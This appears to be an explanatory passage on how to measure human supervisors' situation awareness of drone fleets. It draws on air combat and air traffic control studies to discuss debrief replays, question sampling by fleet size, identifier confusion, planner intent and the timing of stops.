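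In *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (2021), Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues tested the method with 39 combat-ready F/A-18 pilots flying in groups of four. Groups with more accurate awareness performed better, but the benefit shrank as awareness improved. Performance was related most strongly to Level 1 awareness and least to Level 3. Harris and colleagues consider this consistent with Endsley's theory, in which the higher levels build on the lower ones. Another possible reason is that pilots find it harder to recall what they expected than what they saw, which would make Level 3 scores less reliable.

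The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Harris and colleagues point out that a group with an advantage can control the fight, which makes it easier to keep track of events. Its pilots may also find the fight easier to explain afterward because it went as they had planned.

Mansikka, Harris and Virtanen (2023), in *Accuracy and Similarity of Team Situation Awareness in Simulated Air Combat*, added a score for how closely the pilots agreed with each other. Agreement matters when team members are wrong. If a drone supervisor thinks drone 5 is working and a technician on the riverbank thinks it has landed, one may question the other's account, but if both think it is working when it is hovering under the deck, neither has a reason to check.

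The scores depend heavily on the instructor, who decides what counts as a significant decision, when to ask a follow-up question and whether a Level 2 answer is accurate. *Normative performance measurement in simulated air combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence about this kind of judgment, although its observers scored how well pilots followed tactical procedures, not what the pilots knew. On average, 74% of the observers' scores matched the intended answers, but the match ranged from 50% to 85% across missions. A drone company that used debrief scores to compare displays would need at least two people to score the same interviews independently.

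Mistakes in a debrief can affect training as well as research. In *Improving pilots' tactical decisions in air combat training*, Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2024) warn that a shallow or narrow debrief can give trainee pilots incomplete or false feedback about their awareness, and may even teach them the wrong lessons.

### How a replay helps and contaminates recall

A replay makes retrospective questions much easier to understand. "What was drone 5 doing at 2:05?" means little to an operator who was not watching the clock, but they may remember the moment when they see the map as it looked then. The instructor can also choose the decisions that mattered and ask about several from one mission without interrupting it.

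The replay may also reveal the answer to a question. If it shows drone 5 motionless under the deck, a supervisor who missed this during the mission may believe they noticed it at the time. The danger is greater when the reconstruction includes information that was never on the supervisor's screen, such as a drone's true position during a GPS failure. Knowing how the mission ended can also distort the supervisor's memory of what they expected, as it did for Fischhoff and Beyth's students.

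The interviewer can also give away the answer in the wording of a question, as in "Did you notice that drone 5 had stopped?" Asking "What did you think drone 5 was doing?" avoids this, but an instructor who asks only about drones that were in trouble still reveals that something went wrong with them. Supervisors may also be reluctant to admit ignorance to someone who is evaluating them.

To limit these effects, the interviewer can ask each question before showing the replay, write down the answer, and then ask again afterward. The first answer is a better measure of what the supervisor remembers unaided. The second may come from a real memory or from something learned in the replay, so the two should be scored separately. The replay should show only what was on the supervisor's own screen, and the interviewer can cover drone 5 when asking about it. Radio calls and messages from the mission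 can help settle doubtful cases.

A researcher could also show the replay to people who did not fly the mission and ask them the same factual questions. If they score as well as the supervisors, the supervisors' answers could have come from the replay, and a high score would be weak evidence of what the supervisors knew during the mission.

Replays can also affect the next mission. Dallas and colleagues used screen recordings, among other methods, to train people between two trials. A researcher who holds a full debrief after every flight is therefore giving participants extra training, and has to account for it when analysing the later flights. If each supervisor tests two displays, it is safer to ask a short set of final-state questions after each mission and leave the replay until after both missions, although the supervisor will have forgotten more of the first mission by then.

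## How adding vehicles changes what a score means

A short set of final-state questions covers a smaller share of the situation as the fleet grows. Suppose a supervisor may need six facts about each drone: its position, altitude, charge, GPS status, current task and next task. That makes 30 facts for five drones and 90 for 15. Twelve questions would test 40% of the facts about the smaller fleet but 13% of those about the larger one.

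Asking about a smaller share of the facts does little harm if the researcher only wants an average. Pollsters can estimate an election result by questioning a tiny fraction of voters, because their accuracy depends mainly on how many people they ask. If an operator knows 60% of the facts and never guesses, the margin of error on 12 randomly chosen questions is about 22 percentage points with 5 drones and 26 with 15. Both margins are wide mainly because the operator answers only 12 questions.

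Operators, however, act on particular facts. Suppose three facts are urgent, such as a low battery on a drone far from home. Twelve randomly chosen questions would cover at least one of them 80% of the time with 5 drones, but only 35% of the time with 15. After most missions with 15 drones, the researcher would have no evidence about whether the operator knew any of the urgent facts.

### Two operators and two rankings

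Two hypothetical operators each supervise 20 drones, three of which need attention. Operator A knows everything about those three and nothing about the other 17. Operator B knows half the facts about every drone. Each question has four options, and both operators guess at random when they don't know the answer.

If the researcher chooses drones at random, 15% of the questions will on average be about the three that need attention. A answers all of those correctly and a quarter of the others, so A's expected score is

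0.15 × 100% + 0.85 × 25% = 36%.

B knows half the answers and guesses a quarter of the rest, which gives 62.5% for any choice of drones.

| Questions about | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Drones chosen at random from all 20 | 36% | 62.5% |
| Only the three drones that need attention | 100% | 62.5% |

The choice of questions reverses the operators' ranking. Correcting for guesses does not fix this, because operator A still knows only 15% of all the facts and operator B knows 50%. If exactly half the questions were about the three drones, the operators would tie.

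A's score also depends on the size of the fleet. With the same three drones in trouble, A would score 70% on random questions in a fleet of 5 and 36% in a fleet of 20, despite knowing just as much about the drones that need help. A researcher who plotted these scores against fleet size might conclude that A had lost track of the mission. *FleetScape* partly avoided this by asking pilots which problems had stopped their drones.

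Which operator is better depends on the job. A's narrow knowledge may be enough if the software reliably announces every new problem, but B has a better chance of noticing if a fourth drone starts to fail without an alarm.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, show why noticing matters so much. They start from the same kind of estimate that *FleetScape* used, based on how long a vehicle can work alone and how long the operator takes to help it. They then add the time that the vehicle spends waiting for help:

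number of vehicles = time alone / (time helping + time waiting) + 1.

Suppose a drone can work alone for 240 seconds and then needs 25 seconds of help. If drones never wait for help, one operator can handle at most 10.6 of them. If the operator takes 20 seconds to notice each problem, the limit falls to 6.3.

In a simulation with four attack drones, waiting times reduced the predicted limit on drones per operator by up to 67%, and the largest source of delay was operators not realizing that a drone needed attention. Even when the drones were so automated that operators only handled exceptions, the reduction was 36%. A researcher who can ask only one question about a large fleet should therefore probably ask which drones need attention. If there are several questions, this one should come before any that name the drones in trouble.

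### What air traffic controllers keep track of

Air traffic controllers have long supervised more aircraft than most drone operators do, and they seem to behave partly like operator A. In *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, Endsley and Rodgers (1997) showed 20 controllers re-creations of real incidents in which aircraft had come too close together. They stopped each re-creation twice and had the controllers mark the aircraft on a blank map and answer questions about them.

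There were about 13 aircraft on average, and the controllers marked 67% of them. Their knowledge of the aircraft declined quickly once there were more than about eight to ten. But they identified 86% of the pairs that were too close or soon would be, and this percentage did not fall significantly as traffic increased. They seem to have given other details less attention so they could watch for conflicts.

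The 86% is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers did not count false alarms. Also, two minutes before 10 of the 14 incidents, none of the four controllers watching named the pair involved. They were much better at recognizing a conflict once it had happened. Supervisors who rarely saw a failure coming could likewise score high in a drone study if its questions covered only current failures.

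### Remembering a drone but not its number

A question about "drone 14" tests both whether the operator remembers which drone is number 14 and whether they know the fact in question. The controllers correctly gave the number in the call sign for only 38% of the aircraft they had marked. They got about 80% of the letters right, which usually identify the airline.

Endsley and Rodgers also cite a 1991 study by Mogford and Tansley in which trainees who actively controlled simulated traffic reported 86% of positions correctly but only 55% of call signs. Recalled positions can still be imprecise, however. The experienced controllers' marks were off by an average of 9.6 miles, or about 1.7 centimeters on the map.

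The closest drone evidence is *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025). Five military helicopter pilots gave tasks to up to seven simulated drones named after colors. Eight times, each pilot received a text message asking them to look at a particular drone, and the researchers used eye tracking to measure how long they took to find it.

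Pilots who knew where a drone was looked almost straight at it. When they were less sure, they often looked at a different drone before the right one, particularly one they had used recently. The median search took 0.48 seconds with two drones and 0.67 seconds with seven, but the differences between fleet sizes were not significant. The researchers also added drones gradually, so the pilots had more practice by the time they had seven. The mix-ups are more informative than the search times because they suggest that a pilot can know where several drones are and still confuse their names.

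Identifiers are also part of a disagreement about *Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management* (2018), a study by Shayne Loft and colleagues. Participants tracked contacts, which are vessels that a submarine's sensors have detected. Endsley suggests that using contact numbers in the questions distorted the results. That is plausible, since someone following a ship closely may think of it as "the fast one to the north" rather than "contact 27". But Endsley proposed this explanation after the results were known, and testing it would require asking the same questions with and without the numbers.

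The problem is probably worse in a fleet of identical drones, which differ only in their ID numbers and what they are doing. Suppose an operator knows the charge of 80% of the drones when someone points to them on a map, but can match only 38% of the drones to their ID numbers. If the two kinds of knowledge are unrelated, the operator will be able to answer only about 30% of questions such as "How much charge does drone 14 have?", and the score will understate how much the operator knows about the fleet.

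Identifiers still matter in some studies. Controllers address aircraft by call sign, and Endsley and Rodgers connect poor memory for call signs with real errors in which controllers did not catch a pilot's mistaken reply. A supervisor who types "14 return to base" also needs the right number, while one who taps the drone on a map hardly needs it. The questions should therefore identify drones the same way the control station does.

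Drone researchers could copy the method used in *Aircraft Importance and Its Relevance to Situation Awareness* (Gronlund, Ohrt and colleagues, 1998). Eleven air traffic controllers first marked every aircraft's position from memory. The researchers then gave them a map showing all the aircraft and call signs and asked about altitude and speed, so a controller who had forgotten a call sign could still answer the altitude question. The controllers matched call signs to their own marks only after seeing this map, which could have helped them. A drone study should have operators label their own marks before they see the map.

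### What a drone is doing and what its planner intends

An operator may know a drone's state without knowing what its planning software will do next. Suppose an operator knows that drone 9 is hovering beside the bridge with 60% of its charge, but not that the planner is holding it there until another drone passes. The operator may then send drone 9 into the other drone's path. Knowing the plan but not the state is also dangerous. An operator may know that drone 9 is supposed to fly home but not that it has lost GPS and can't.

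The controllers who watched the re-creations had similar difficulty with instructions that other people had given. They correctly identified only 23% of the aircraft that had not yet completed an instruction, such as a climb to a new altitude. Drone supervisors may be in a similar position, since software gives most of the instructions. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) cites an experiment by Gombolay and colleagues in which people preferred highly autonomous robot teammates but knew less about the team's actions as autonomy increased.

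Questions that mix the two kinds of knowledge produce scores that are hard to interpret. Gronlund and colleagues asked controllers about pairs of aircraft in which one was climbing through the other's altitude. Controllers gave the right altitude for 72% of the level aircraft but only 18% of the climbing ones. The correct answer for a climbing aircraft was the altitude it had been told to reach, and the researchers suspected that some controllers had tried to give its current altitude instead. Accepting either answer, with a tolerance of 2,000 feet for the current altitude, raised the score for climbing aircraft only to 30%, so the wording explains at most a small part of the failure. The researchers could check this only because they had recorded both altitudes.

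Replanning makes projection questions even harder to score. Suppose drone 6 is flying to pier 9 when the mission stops. Thirty seconds later, the planner would have sent it to pier 11 to replace a drone that had lost GPS. An operator who answers "pier 9" knows the current plan, while one who answers "pier 11" has predicted the change. Adding "if nobody intervenes" to the question does not settle which answer is correct, because the planner would make the change without human help.

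The researcher can separate these into two questions:

- "According to the current plan, where will drone 6 go next?" The correct answer is in the plan that the software had saved when the mission stopped.
- "Where will drone 6 be in two minutes if no person intervenes?" The correct answer comes from running the simulation onward with the planner still working.

The planner is more likely to change its plan when the fleet is larger. If each drone has a 5% chance of a problem in the next two minutes, and any problem makes the planner reassign the fleet, the chance of a new plan is 23% with 5 drones and 64% with 20. Operators who correctly describe the plan on the screen would therefore make more wrong predictions with the larger fleet, even if they were equally attentive.

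Chance events such as gusts of wind can also make a single simulated future misleading. To check for this, the researcher could run the simulation 100 times from the same moment. If drone 6 goes to pier 11 in 95 of the runs, pier 11 can serve as the correct answer. If it goes there in only 55, an operator who says "pier 9" may have made a reasonable prediction, and the researcher should probably drop the question or ask how likely each pier is.

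Hussein and Abbass consider factual tests unusable in real missions, partly because nobody knows the correct answers in advance. But a reliable log can supply the answers to questions asked afterward about the drones' state, so their objection is too strict for those questions. It is fair for questions about what the drones would have done without the supervisor, because a real mission has only one outcome, which the supervisor may have changed.

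### Questions about the whole group

Questions about individual vehicles can stop making sense when there are enough of them. A supervisor who directs 40 drones as a single search party may never choose a destination for any one drone. According to Hussein and Abbass, the supervisor of a swarm needs to understand the state of the swarm, the relevant surroundings and the progress of the mission. An evaluator could therefore ask which part of the search area the drones have not covered, whether they are spreading out or bunching together, and how many have failed.

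These group-level questions should replace questions about individual drones when the operator commands the group and one drone can easily do another's work. They are a poor replacement when the operator's decision depends on which drone is involved. For example, an operator who knows that 39 of the 40 drones are healthy still needs to know which one is about to come down on a road.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that displays that summarize a swarm can reduce workload, but operators often still need to see individual drones to diagnose faults. Their experiments asked a question at a level between the whole swarm and the individual drone. Thirty-four online participants watched 7-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colors. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and participants named its color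 at the end. With 24 drones, a correct answer narrows the missing drone down to one of about six, which might be enough if the colors stood for teams but not if someone had to retrieve the drone.

Hunt and colleagues also found that accuracy tended to be lower when the swarm had grown by eight or more drones since the previous clip than when its size had stayed the same. They give no significance tests for this pattern, and short clips are very different from a real mission. Still, a researcher who compares fleets of 8 and 16 should vary the order, because a score with 16 drones may partly reflect the jump from 8.

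Group-level questions need careful wording because summaries can hide problems. An average charge of 55% could mean that all 20 drones are at 55%, or that ten are at 85% and ten have reached the 25% limit. Asking how many drones are below 30% distinguishes these cases. Operators may also guess totals from experience. If about one drone in ten usually fails, an operator who has seen nothing can answer "two" for a fleet of 20 and often be right or nearly right. Asking the operator to mark the part of the map with the most failures makes such guesses less useful.

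### How well the remedies work

Researchers have tried some of these remedies with drones or other robots, but using a remedy does not by itself show that it measures awareness better.

| Remedy | Use with drones or other robots | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Weight answers by priority | No known test | It would rank supervisors more fairly |
| Ask group-level questions | *FleetScape* used totals for drones and buildings | They reflect awareness of a large fleet better than questions about individuals |
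| Collect answers on a map | Wattearachchi and colleagues used a grid for simulated robots | Operators lose fewer points than with numbered lists |
| Stop several times without warning | *FleetScape*, Wattearachchi and colleagues, and Dallas and colleagues used several freezes | Several short missions, each with one final stop, would work as well |

The argument for priority weights comes mostly from air traffic control. Gronlund and colleagues found that controllers remembered the positions of important and unimportant aircraft about equally well, but usually remembered exact altitudes better for aircraft that might come into conflict. They conclude that measures of awareness should not treat all aircraft as equally important. *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control* (Michailovs, 2019) describes a similar approach for submarine teams, in which the score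 for a team's tactical picture adds up the position errors for all contacts, weighted by priority. This score measures the team's performance rather than its answers to questions.

A small change in the weights can change which operator scores higher. If each of the 17 healthy drones has a weight of 1 and each of the three drones that need attention has a weight of 5, operator A's expected score is 60% and operator B's is 62.5%. If the weight of 5 is raised to 6, A's expected score rises to 64%, which is higher than B's. Few experts could explain why a drone that needs attention should count six times as much as a healthy one rather than five. It is safer to report separate scores for drones that need attention and drones that don't, and to use a weighted total only if the researcher has fixed the weights beforehand.

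The weights should also be based on how much each fact matters to the job, rather than on what operators happen to remember. The climbing aircraft in the altitude questions were on course for a conflict, yet controllers rarely knew the aircraft's assigned altitudes. Gronlund and colleagues point out that 83% of the separation errors at US en route centers in 1993 involved aircraft changing altitude. If researchers gave forgotten facts little weight, the score would barely reflect one of the most dangerous gaps in controllers' knowledge.

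Map answers avoid the problem of numbers, but in larger fleets a mark is more likely to land near a drone by chance. Endsley and Rodgers matched each mark to the closest aircraft. Suppose a researcher does the same with drones scattered at random over one square kilometer, and accepts marks within 100 meters. A random mark has about a 15% chance of being accepted when there are 5 drones and a 47% chance when there are 20. The researcher should therefore match each drone to no more than one mark and compare the score with the score expected from random marks. The controllers' position errors grew with the number of aircraft even though crowding made close matches easier, so their accuracy may have declined more than the measurements showed.

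Adding stops is a simpler way to improve coverage. With 15 drones, 12 random questions have a 35% chance of including at least one of three urgent facts. With four stops and three urgent facts at each, the chance rises to 82%. Four short missions that each end without warning would give the same coverage, but operators would have to build a new picture of the situation each time.

### Asking at important moments

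A random stop may also miss the important moments. If a 15-minute mission has two 45-second GPS failures, a stop at a random time has a 10% chance of falling during one of them. In a study of 24 operators with one stop each, only about two would be stopped during a failure. Nathan Lau, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, favor asking about important moments for a similar reason. In a plant that runs steadily for hours, most random questions would be about readings that have barely changed.

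Endsley objects that this cues participants, who would learn to watch GPS and then score higher than they would in ordinary work.

Her study with Rodgers was open to this objection. Every re-creation stopped at the same two points, two minutes before the incident and at the moment it happened. The researchers did not tell the controllers about the timing, but each controller watched three re-creations and by the third might have expected a conflict at the second stop. The controllers identified 86% of conflicting pairs, and this expectation could have helped them. The researchers had good reason to fix the times, since they wanted to find out what controllers knew when real errors occurred, and random stops would usually have missed those moments.

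Cueing is less of a problem when the questions come only after the mission, because operators can no longer change what they watch. It can still affect the next mission, so stopping every operator during a failure is safe only if each flies a single mission and practice has not already revealed the pattern.

With a larger fleet, a random stop is also more likely to fall during a failure. If 20 drones have eight non-overlapping failures of 45 seconds each in the same 15 minutes, the chance is 40%. The researcher then has less need to time the stop but more need to choose which drones to ask about, and that choice can cue operators just as badly. If the questions are always about drones in trouble, operators will learn to ignore the healthy ones.

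An experiment could measure the cueing directly. Half the operators would fly three missions that all stopped during a failure, and the other half would fly three that stopped at random times. Everyone would then fly the same fourth mission, stop at the same moment and answer the same questions about failing and healthy drones. If Endsley is right, the first group should know more about the failing drones than the second, and perhaps less about the healthy ones.
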